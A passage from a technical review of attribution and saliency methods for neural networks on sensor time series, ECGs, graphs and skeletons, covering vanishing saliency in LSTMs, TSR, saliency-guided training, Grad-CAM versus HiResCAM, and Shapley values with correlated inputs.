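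The gradient still measures local sensitivity correctly, since moving the first reading from 1 to 1.01 has almost no effect on the output. This is the saturation problem again, compounded over 29 cycles. Occlusion with a zero baseline gives the first cycle a score of 0.96 and the others 0. Exact IG gives the same scores, but a numerical estimate can differ from them. The output rises entirely within a tiny part of the path next to the baseline, so a sum over 24 points returns about zero if it misses that part, or a number in the millions if one point is the baseline itself. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ reveals the error.

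An LSTM is less prone to this than the latch. It carries a memory cell from cycle to cycle, and the gradient on the direct path through that cell is multiplied at each cycle by the forget gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. Ismail and colleagues argue that the other terms vanish when the recurrent weights are small, so the forget gate determines how much of the gradient survives. With a gate of 0.9, about 5% survives 29 cycles, and with 0.99, about 75%. How far an LSTM's map fades therefore depends on what the network learned, and anyone with access to the network can read its gate values.

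Ismail and colleagues generated windows of noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, then added a block of ones for one class or subtracted it for the other. When the block was in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's map did not overlap with it at all. But the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate there, about chance, so it had probably not learned to use the block, and a blank map may have been right. The result for a block in steps 30 to 70 is stronger evidence that the map misses relevant readings, because accuracy was 98.6% and the overlap was still 0.000. However, the overlap measure compares raw magnitudes, so very small gradients score near zero wherever they fall. The example maps do still show the bias toward late time steps.

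Their brain-scan experiment is better evidence. Volunteers performed a task in a scanner and then rested, and networks were trained to identify the task from the whole recording. A network trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the readings in the top tenth of the LSTM's gradient map came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the readings selected using a modified network's map lowered it by 6%. So the LSTM relied on readings that its own gradient map had ranked too low.

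### The right time step and the wrong sensors

A 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues showed that distance is only part of the problem. They built 70 data sets of 50 features over 50 time steps, combining ten designs with seven ways of generating noise. The class depended on whether they added a constant to known cells or subtracted it. They trained LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks (TCNs, convolutional networks for long sequences) and transformers, and reported results only for models above 95% accuracy. They compared ten attribution methods with a random ranking.

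They tested each map by masking the top-scoring cells that together held a given share of the total score, then measuring the loss of accuracy. They drew the replacement values from the process that had generated the noise, so a masked cell looked like an ordinary one, although a partly masked block still never occurs in training. They also computed precision, the share of the highlighted cells' score that fell on informative cells, and recall, the share of the informative cells' score that fell on highlighted cells.

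Many maps highlighted the right time steps but marked nearly every feature in them, so recall along the feature axis was very high and precision very low. For LSTMs, masking by any method's ranking was hard to distinguish from masking at random. The methods with the steepest accuracy drops mostly had the lowest precision and recall. One likely reason is that a diffuse map needs more cells to reach, say, 20% of its total score, so masking erases more of the window at each level, including informative cells.

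Ismail and colleagues leave the mechanism behind the smeared columns open, but shared weights probably contribute. An LSTM first multiplies the readings of each cycle by a weight matrix $W$ that is the same at every cycle, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \sum_k W_{ki}\, g_{k,t},$$

where $g_{k,t}$ is the gradient at the $k$-th internal unit at cycle $t$. Suppose the temperature matters only at cycle 5 and the pressure only at cycle 20. With a single unit, the scores are $w_i\, g_t$, so both sensors light up at both cycles. More units can separate them, but a network that already classifies well has little pressure to do so. In the data sets where the informative features never change, training would have to push the weights of the noise features to zero, and again it gains little by finishing the job.

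If this is right, many of the smeared maps are faithful. The network would respond to a change in the sensor at cycle 20, even though that sensor is irrelevant to the task. Other results in the benchmark fit this view. Architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did, and methods that replace a cell and rerun the network, which measure a real effect, were not clearly better than gradients. The benchmark compares maps with how the data were generated, so low precision can result from the network using irrelevant readings as well as from an unfaithful map.

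### Rescaling the map

Since the time steps were usually right, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score time and features separately. Temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the map $R(X)$ for the window.
2. For each time step, set all its features to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This is the step's time score.
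3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, zero one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way to get the feature scores.
4. Give each cell the product of its time score and its feature score.

On a TCN, applying TSR to plain gradients raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was fixed and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. TSR did not help SmoothGrad, probably because the noise SmoothGrad adds also changes the map.

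TSR measures how much masking a reading changes the map, rather than the output. With plain gradients, this works on the latch, because zeroing the first reading returns the state to 0, where the gradients are enormous, so the first cycle gets a huge score and the others get none. It fails on the network $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, because the gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so masking never changes the map and every cell scores zero. Running TSR on IG avoids this, since an IG score includes the reading itself.

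For an engine window of 14 sensors and 30 cycles, TSR needs up to 450 extra maps, or 10,800 gradients if each map is IG with 24 points. Restricting the third step to the top tenth of the cycles reduces this to 72 maps. A faster variant masks each feature once over the whole window and needs only 44 maps, but each score is then the product of one number for the cycle and one for the sensor. If temperature matters at cycle 5 and pressure at cycle 20, the variant also marks temperature at cycle 20 and pressure at cycle 5, which is the confusion TSR was meant to remove. The published pseudocode for the full version also masks each feature over the whole window, while the text and the estimate of computation imply masking one cell at a time, so an implementer should check which version a library contains.

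### Changing the network instead

Input-cell attention, proposed in 2019, gives the gradient a shorter path. At each step, the LSTM receives a combination of all the readings so far, weighted by learned weights, instead of only the current reading, so the final step connects directly to every cycle. In the block experiments, overlap rose from about zero to between 0.10 and 0.12 wherever the block was. Attending only over the last ten steps delayed the fading but didn't prevent it.

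The modified LSTM reached 100% accuracy on most of these data sets, but only 77.6% when the block changed position from window to window. An LSTM with ordinary attention over its states reached 100% in that case, but with a lower overlap. The attention computation also grows with the square of the window length. Most importantly, the method replaces the original network, so a better map from the new network does not explain the original.

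Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, keep the architecture and change the training. For every batch, their procedure computes the gradient, replaces the $k$ inputs with the smallest gradients by random values to get $\tilde{X}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde{X})\big).$$

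The first term is the usual classification loss. The second penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for the original and the masked input, so the network learns not to depend on inputs with small gradients. Memory use doubles. On an image network, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and full training took about 2.6 hours instead of 47 minutes.

On the 2020 benchmark, the gain depended on the architecture. The table shows each precision minus the precision of a random ranking, averaged over ten data sets.

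| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, guided | IG, ordinary training | IG, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

Guided training helped the networks that already had usable maps. The plain LSTM stayed below random, and the transformer got slightly worse. Attention connects every cycle directly, yet the transformer's gradient scores were negative, so a short path from output to input is not enough to produce a usable map. In a separate experiment with early, middle and late blocks, guided training did remove the LSTM's preference for late steps, so it seems to remedy vanishing saliency better than the confusion of features.

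### How the remedies have fared

Independent checks of TSR are scarce. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, called its explanation quality "under-studied". They reproduced the original problem by hiding real single-sensor recordings among columns of noise. The methods found the important times, but on TCNs and transformers they did not separate the real column from the noise. They also moved each recording within the frame and compared the rankings of its cells across positions. For IG on one data set, the rank correlation was 0.85 with an LSTM, 0.06 with a TCN and 0.03 with a transformer. The LSTM's high correlation is weak evidence of consistency, because a map that always brightens towards the end of the recording would also score highly.

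*An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a study of lung function from CT scans, nevertheless applies TSR to IG, on the grounds that sequential dependencies mislead the unmodified methods. But comparisons of new methods tend to omit TSR. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), for example, tested 13 existing methods, but not TSR, mainly on a gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM).

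Their result favors gradients more than the 2020 benchmark did. They removed readings one at a time in order of absolute score and summed the absolute changes in the output, so that opposite effects could not cancel. On hospital mortality predictions, IG scored 0.342, compared with 0.204 for the best method designed for time series. On synthetic data with planted relevant readings, IG had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.43. The low recall could come from vanishing saliency or from a network that needs fewer than half of the planted readings, and these results do not establish which. A method's rating can also depend on the predicted class, an effect that *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates.

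Jang and colleagues' own method, TIMING, changes the IG path. Ordinary IG scales the whole window up from zero, so the readings keep their proportions to one another. TIMING keeps random segments at their real values while it scales the rest, and averages over many such choices. The score rose only to 0.366 on the hospital data but doubled, from 0.752 to 1.578, on recordings from boilers. But TIMING's attributions no longer sum to the change in output.

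*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for slightly altered inputs, makes gradient maps sharper but sometimes unstable. The paper adds a step that smooths the network's feature maps to restore stability.

Two proposals from late 2026 do not use the gradient of a single reading. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) studies selective state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose state update has the form $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, with coefficients that depend on the input. Unrolling this update gives the last state as a sum with one term per step, $A_T \cdots A_{t+1} B_t x_t$. The long product appears again, but here it is the share of $x_t$ that remains in the state, so a small value means that the network has forgotten the reading. READ needs only one forward pass, and on video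 it matched methods that need much more computation. However, this kind of decomposition treats the coefficients as fixed, so it ignores a reading's effect on them.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, consider a single time step too small a unit to explain, so they score named stretches of a signal, such as the sharp ventricular spike in a heartbeat. When they remove a stretch, they replace it with a plausible generated one. This suits networks that respond to shapes or rhythms, for which maps over time can fail, as *Time series saliency maps* (2025) notes. But the advantage depends on the test. On synthetic data, GRAIL's faithfulness score was 0.872 when the test also used generated replacements and −0.184 when it used cruder ones.

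### Is one score per reading enough?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that these repairs do not go far enough, because maps with one score per reading do not separate direct influence from influence that passes through other readings. The paper covers networks that forecast several variables at once, and explanations of their behaviour over a whole data set.

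What a network has learned can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from an input reading to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" (directed acyclic graph) if thresholding its scores gives a graph that implies the same independences. Networks that agree on all realistic data must therefore get the same scores, and a reading must score zero if it is independent of the forecast given the other readings.

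The test cases have one sensor and two time steps. In the first two, the later reading is $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \text{noise}$, and the networks are $f_1 = \beta x_2$ and $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$. In the third, $x_2$ is exactly $\delta x_1$ and the network is $f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$, whose second term is zero on all real data. By the paper's standard, $x_1$ should have a nonzero score only for $f_2$.

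| Score for $x_1$ | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should not be 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and ShapTime estimate Shapley values. FIT replaces a reading with a sample that fits the rest of the window, and Dynamask learns a mask that blurs the readings it hides.

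These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. Gradients, IG and KernelSHAP all separate $f_1$ from $f_2$, so they do not confuse direct with indirect influence here. According to the paper's theorem, both marginal and conditional SHAP must give $x_1$ credit under $f_1$. Marginal SHAP cannot, because $f_1$ does not use $x_1$, so adding $x_1$ to any set of inputs changes nothing. The paper is also inconsistent about the single-score format. Its abstract denies that the format is the main fault, but a later section calls the failure representational "at its root".

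The verdict on the remaining network, $f_3$, depends on the question being asked. With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, and readings $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, both $f_1$ and $f_3$ return 1. If a fault changes the first reading to 3, $f_1$ still returns 1, but $f_3$ returns 0.75. An engineer who wants to know how $f_3$ responds to a faulty reading needs the nonzero score. Requiring equal scores for the two networks would hide this difference.

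The definition of the graph also fails in this case. Because $x_2$ is exactly $\delta x_1$, either reading determines both the other and the forecast. Each reading is therefore independent of the forecast given the other, so the definition, applied literally, removes both arrows, even for $f_1$, which is just a multiple of $x_2$. Occlusion had the same problem with redundant sensors.

The criterion barely applies to a single prediction, because statistical independence is a property of a distribution, not of one window. In the engine task, an arrow from temperature to predicted life would be correct because temperature matters for worn engines, but a zero gradient for a particular healthy engine would also be correct. The paper replaces the heatmap with an array that has one entry for each combination of input variable, time and forecast variable. This helps when a network forecasts 14 sensors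 at once, because a single map summed over the forecasts hides which sensor influences which. For a network that returns one number, the array is an ordinary heatmap. The paper leaves open how to fill in the array so that both requirements hold in general.

Lagged dependencies can still matter for a single prediction if the question is about the machine as well as the network. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model of how the hidden factors behind a signal influence one another over time. Their method, TimePNS, changes one factor, carries the change forward to later steps, reconstructs the signal and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. The final explanation is again a mask over readings, so a flat map can account for lagged effects.

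However, it measures something different from the gradient. Suppose $f_1 = 2x_2$ and $x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + \text{noise}$, and treat the readings as the factors. Lowering $x_1$ by 1 and carrying the change forward lowers $x_2$ by 0.5 and the output by 1. Lowering $x_1$ in the network's input while holding $x_2$ fixed does not change the output. The first result depends on both the network and the machine's behaviour as the learned model represents it, while the second depends only on the network.

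## Does Grad-CAM locate the evidence in a signal or a graph?

Grad-CAM follows the gradient back only as far as an inner layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one, rather than to the input readings. It builds the heatmap from the activations at that layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer for photographs as a compromise. Deep layers respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and the last convolutional layer still preserves the patterns' locations, which the fully connected layers after it lose. The maps got progressively worse when they used earlier layers.

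For a sensor window, suppose the chosen layer has several filters, or channels. Channel $k$ produces a feature map with one activation $A^k_t$ at each of $T'$ positions in time. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to every activation, then averages over time to give each channel a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_t}.$$

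It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the channels and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU step):

$$L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_t\Big).$$

Pooling layers often make $T'$ shorter than the window, so the last step stretches the scores to the window's length by interpolation.

The ReLU step suits a classifier, where positive totals are evidence for the class. In the engine task, the output is remaining life, so the same step keeps the evidence that the engine is healthy and deletes the evidence of wear. For a prediction of 20 cycles, standard Grad-CAM would highlight whatever kept the prediction from being even lower. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows the evidence of wear instead. Selvaraju and colleagues propose this reversal for classifiers, to find regions that count against a class.

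### What averaging does to the map

Suppose a layer with two channels and four positions is followed by one fully connected layer that multiplies each of the eight activations by its own weight and adds the results. The gradients are these weights.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1: activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Channel 1: weight | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2: activation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
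| Channel 2: weight | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Contribution to the output | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 4. Averaging gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of −0.5. Position 4 gets the highest Grad-CAM score, even though both of its weights are zero and it therefore cannot affect the output. Position 2 contributed as much as position 1, but its score before the ReLU is −1, so it disappears from the map.

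Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw. A single weight per channel can only scale the whole feature map or flip its sign, so the heatmap cannot show that the network uses a channel at one position and ignores it at another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

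$$L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_t}\, A^k_t\Big).$$

HiResCAM is input times gradient, applied to the feature maps instead of the readings. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the terms before the ReLU are the numbers that the network adds to a constant to get its output, so HiResCAM is exact for that convolutional layer.

Many networks instead average each channel over all positions (global average pooling) before the fully connected layer. Every position in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map up to a constant factor. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on any other design, such as a network with several fully connected layers or Abdullah's engine network, which has a recurrent part after the convolutions. In these networks,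 HiResCAM still gives zero to any position that the later layers don't use, because the gradient there is zero, but its scores may not add up to the output. It can also miss evidence where the later layers are saturated, as the gradient did for the two redundant sensors.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the flaw in a trained network. They built an image classifier whose first fully connected layer had its weights fixed at zero for the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last feature map, so nothing in the bottom 24% of the picture could influence its output. Its top-five accuracy was still 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without this restriction. They then tested it on pictures of two animals of the same kind, one of them in the part that could not influence the output.

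Grad-CAM highlighted part of the invisible animal. The invisible strip held about 22% of the map's L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared scores). The strip's share was exactly 0% with HiResCAM and would be 49% in a uniform map, so Grad-CAM concentrated on the part that the network could use. But a viewer cannot tell which highlighted regions are false.

They also prove that, in a simpler network with random weights, Grad-CAM scores in the invisible part are positive on average wherever the image has some content. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because the scores average zero before the ReLU, and setting the negative values of any such distribution to zero makes its average positive.

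Grad-CAM passes the weight-scrambling test despite this flaw, and people tend to like its maps. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. On one of the two networks tested, Grad-CAM maps also overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM). Both networks ended in a single fully connected layer, so HiResCAM was exact for the last convolutional layer and Grad-CAM was not. Choosing a method by overlap with expert annotations would therefore have favoured the less faithful one on that network.

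### From the layer back to the readings

Even a map that is exact for the last convolutional layer is inexact for the input. In the network with the invisible strip, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the prediction. The other 37% could, because activations just above the cut respond to pixels well below it. Stretching the map to the size of the picture ignored this, since it matched each activation only to the pixels directly underneath.

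An activation's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. With three convolutional layers whose filters each span five cycles, an activation at cycle 15 depends on the readings from cycle 9 to cycle 21, which is 13 of the 30 cycles in an engine window. The map doesn't show which of those 13 mattered. Suppose each of the three layers has learned to copy the value from two cycles earlier. A spike at cycle 9 then produces an activation at cycle 15, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM highlight cycle 15, where an engineer would find nothing unusual in the readings.

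Grad-CAM's coarse localization may explain a poor result on photographs of industrial parts. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) blanked pixels in order of their Grad-CAM score and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, which is lower when confidence falls sooner. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on one network and 0.544 on the other, compared with 0.498 and 0.508 for random orders. The networks were a ResNet and a DenseNet, which normally end in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients is probably not the cause. The cause could instead be the enlargement of the layer's coarse map to the size of the image, or the test itself, since blanking pixels makes the picture unlike anything in training.

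### Twelve leads, one score

Grad-CAM can fail to show which sensor a network relied on. A one-dimensional convolution usually takes the sensors as input channels, and each filter in the first layer adds them together. The feature maps after that have a time axis but no sensor axis, so Grad-CAM returns one score per time step.

Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with heart recordings in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical pathway between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which doctors must locate before destroying it with a catheter. The network had to place the pathway in one of 24 regions, using 200 time steps from a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG). The data were 8,842 simulated recordings from a virtual heart modelled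 on one healthy person.

They trained three versions of the network:

| Input format | Test accuracy | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| 12 leads as separate channels | 95.48% | 200 scores, one per time step |
| 12 leads joined end to end | 91.98% | Fewer scores than the 2,400 readings, so it needs stretching |
| Leads and time as a two-dimensional image | 95.03% | 2,400 scores, one per lead and time step |

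The most accurate version gave a map that could not separate the leads, which cardiologists compare. All three versions end in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients did not cause this loss of separation. Ragonesi and colleagues instead explained the image version, which was less accurate by under half a percentage point. This is a reasonable choice when people will also use the image version, but it would not explain a multi-channel network already in service.

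The image version restores the lead axis but doesn't fully separate the leads. Its square filters also span neighbouring columns, so a score in one lead's column partly reflects the leads next to it, and which leads are neighbours depends on the column order. Three layers of filters three columns wide would reach three leads to either side. Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between leads may influence the scores.

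Ragonesi and colleagues then ranked the leads by their share of the total score over all correctly classified test recordings. Lead V2, on the chest, came first, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. An earlier study with the same virtual heart had also found V2 the most sensitive to the pathway's position, which they take as support for the maps. They add that V2's rank may partly reflect the orientation of that one person's heart and the placement of the electrodes. The ranking also uses Guided Grad-CAM, whose Guided Backpropagation component partly copies the input. A lead that varies a lot with the pathway's position probably also has large deflections, and a method that copies the input would favour it even if the network were untrained. Repeating the ranking on a network with random weights would show how much of it depends on what the network learned.

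### Scores for nodes

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, carried Grad-CAM over to graphs by averaging over nodes instead of positions. If $H^{(l)}_{nk}$ is feature $k$ of node $n$ after layer $l$, and the graph has $N$ nodes, then

$$\alpha^{(l)}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f}{\partial H^{(l)}_{nk}}, \qquad L^{(l)}_n = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^{(l)}_k H^{(l)}_{nk}\Big).$$

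Their network keeps one vector per node in every layer, so the map doesn't need to be stretched to fit the input, as an image map does. But in a late layer, the knee's vector also contains information from the knee's neighbours, so the map is less precise than it looks. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) traces this mixing with a computation graph, which has a copy of each node for every layer and arrows to each node from its neighbours in the previous layer.

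Grad-CAM can give its highest score to a node whose input contributed nothing to the output. In a simple example, a graph connects a hip to a knee and the knee to an ankle, and their input features are 1, 0 and 1. One layer adds the neighbours' features to each joint's own, which gives 1, 2 and 1. The output is the average, 4/3. Grad-CAM scores the joints 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the knee ranks first even though its input was zero. The hip and ankle inputs contributed the whole output, 2/3 each.

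Since this network ends in global average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same scores as Grad-CAM. These scores correctly describe the final node vectors and add up to the output. The error comes entirely from treating a final vector's score as a score for the joint's own input. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes the assumption behind this interpretation as heuristic and notes that it may not be true.

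Using an earlier layer gives a sharper location, but the gradient then passes through more of the network and usually differs from node to node. Averaging it over the nodes therefore brings back the flaw in the two-channel example. Pope and colleagues also tried averaging the maps from all the layers, and *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) adopted this to get smoother scores for tissue graphs. But the maps have different errors, so their average has no clear meaning in terms of the inputs.

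Pope and colleagues' measurements give little evidence that Grad-CAM locates evidence precisely. They tested two-class problems on molecules and on graphs of the objects in a photograph. Grad-CAM highlighted almost no node for both classes, and the two maps together covered more than 90% of the nodes in every task, so the method mostly divided the graph between the classes. Averaging over layers raised the coverage above 99%. Pope and colleagues count the low overlap as a strength of Grad-CAM, but it probably occurs because training pushes the final weights of two competing classes in opposite directions. One class's map before the ReLU is then roughly the other's with the signs reversed, so the ReLU leaves each node highlighted for only one class.

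### Skeletons

A skeleton network also mixes information across time. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2018) uses a graph with edges between connected joints and across frames, so a vector in a late layer for one joint in one frame combines information from nearby joints and frames.

Tempel and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with SHAP on two networks of this type. One recognised everyday actions in NTU RGB+D, which contains 56,880 recordings of 60 actions, and they explained its results for three of those actions. The other screened 557 videos of infants aged 9 to 18 weeks, cut into five-second windows, for signs of cerebral palsy. Each network has four input branches that merge into a main branch. The inputs are position, velocity, acceleration and the "bones" between joints. SHAP scores the readings that enter these branches, relative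 to a sample of 100 training examples. Grad-CAM scores the activations of whichever layer the user picks.

SHAP and Grad-CAM ranked the body points differently. At one moment in a recording of someone picking something up, SHAP ranked the head and shoulders highest, while Grad-CAM ranked the left limbs highest. They agreed somewhat more on the infants. For one infant with cerebral palsy, SHAP ranked both knees highest, as did Grad-CAM when it used the last attention layer. The disagreement does not show which method is wrong, because they score different things and SHAP depends on its own assumptions about missing inputs.

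Grad-CAM also disagreed with itself. Tempel and colleagues took the last attention layer of the main branch as a reference and computed the rank correlation between its map and the maps from other layers:

| Layer | NTU RGB+D | Infants |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the four input branches | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Attention layer of the four input branches | −0.14 to −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
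| Temporal convolution in the main branch | 0.24 | −0.13 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM is unsuitable for separating input features such as velocity and acceleration, and that SHAP does this better. The last row is more worrying for ordinary use because it compares two layers in the main branch, where a user would normally apply Grad-CAM. For the infants, the rankings from these two layers were almost unrelated. A caption that names the method but not the layer therefore omits a choice that can greatly change the result.

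Tempel and colleagues tested the rankings by altering the learned edge weights attached to the top-ranked body points, one point after another, and measuring how far performance fell. On all three actions, following the Grad-CAM ranking eventually lowered performance more than following SHAP's. SHAP's ranking lowered it as much or more at first, but the effect levelled off after about six points for picking something up and four for putting on a shoe. On the infant videos, performance fell sharply with the Grad-CAM ranking from the temporal convolution, especially after four points, and steadily with SHAP's.

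The ranking from the infant network's attention layer gave erratic curves. That layer highlights important frames and activates all the joints in them together, so it gives little information about which joint matters. The action network's attention layer weights joints instead, and its curves fell smoothly. Layers with the same name and position can therefore show which frames matter in one network and which joints matter in another.

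Overall, both methods beat a random order, which Tempel and colleagues take as evidence that the methods are reliable. This is weak evidence, because a fixed list that always put the most mobile joints first might also beat a random order, even though it ignores the individual prediction.

They also warn that the test may favour Grad-CAM, because it changes the connections inside the graph layers, close to where Grad-CAM takes its scores, but doesn't change the readings that SHAP scores. For the action recordings, they averaged the scores over the whole video before ranking the joints, so a joint that mattered only for a moment could rank low under either method. The two methods differ more clearly in speed. One Grad-CAM run on the infant data took 0.35 hours, while SHAP needed five passes of 3.25 hours each because graphics memory was limited.

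## What do Shapley values measure when sensors are correlated?

SHAP gives every sensor reading its own score, which Grad-CAM often cannot do. Computing these scores requires estimating the network's output with some readings missing, but a network with 14 sensor inputs cannot run on only nine, so someone must choose values for the other five. When sensors are correlated, this choice can determine which sensor SHAP attributes the prediction to.

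Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the amount that input $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is the input's average contribution over all orderings. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. No other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

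- Completeness: the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two functions, its scores are the sums of their scores.

All four axioms concern $v$, but the network supplies only one value of $v$, the full prediction $v(D) = f(x)$, and the user has to define the rest. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that Shapley values satisfy the axioms for whichever $v$ they are computed from. The axioms therefore cannot help the user choose between definitions of $v$.

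### Filling in the missing sensors

The simplest definition replaces missing inputs with the values of a single baseline. Most SHAP software instead averages the output over many replacement values, and there are two main ways to draw them. Independent filling takes the missing readings from randomly chosen training examples and ignores the readings that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

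Conditional filling draws only values that fit the present readings:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the present readings and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones. Independent filling is also called "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional filling is also called "observational". Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

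Suppose a network computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings of two sensors. The two readings are always equal. Their average over time is zero, and their current value is 2.

| | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither sensor present | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only sensor 1 present | 2 | 2 |
| Output with only sensor 2 present | 0 | 2 |
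| Output with both present | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of sensor 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of sensor 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two filling methods differ only when sensor 2 is present and sensor 1 is missing. Independent filling then gives sensor 1 random values that average zero, while conditional filling gives it the value 2, as implied by sensor 2's reading. Sensor 2 therefore gets half the credit under conditional filling, although the network never uses it.

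Real sensors are rarely exact copies, but the effect also occurs when they are imperfectly correlated. If both sensors follow a joint normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional score of sensor 2 is $\rho x_2/2$. When the correlation is 0.9 and both sensors read 2, sensor 2 gets 0.9 and sensor 1 gets the other 1.1.

This does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to $v$. Under conditional filling, $v$ changes when sensor 2 is added, because sensor 2 carries information about sensor 1. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which works through a binary version of this example, argues that independent filling is right because users care about whether $f$ depends on the sensor. Setting one input by hand does not alter the others, so the missing ones should keep their usual distribution. The original SHAP paper defined the scores with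 conditional filling and used independent filling as an approximation. On this argument, the approximation was the better definition, and later attempts to improve it by modelling the correlations were a mistake.

Independent filling has its own cost. It runs the network on inputs such as $(2, -1)$, which two identical sensors can never produce. This is harmless when the network ignores sensor 2, but consider

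$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

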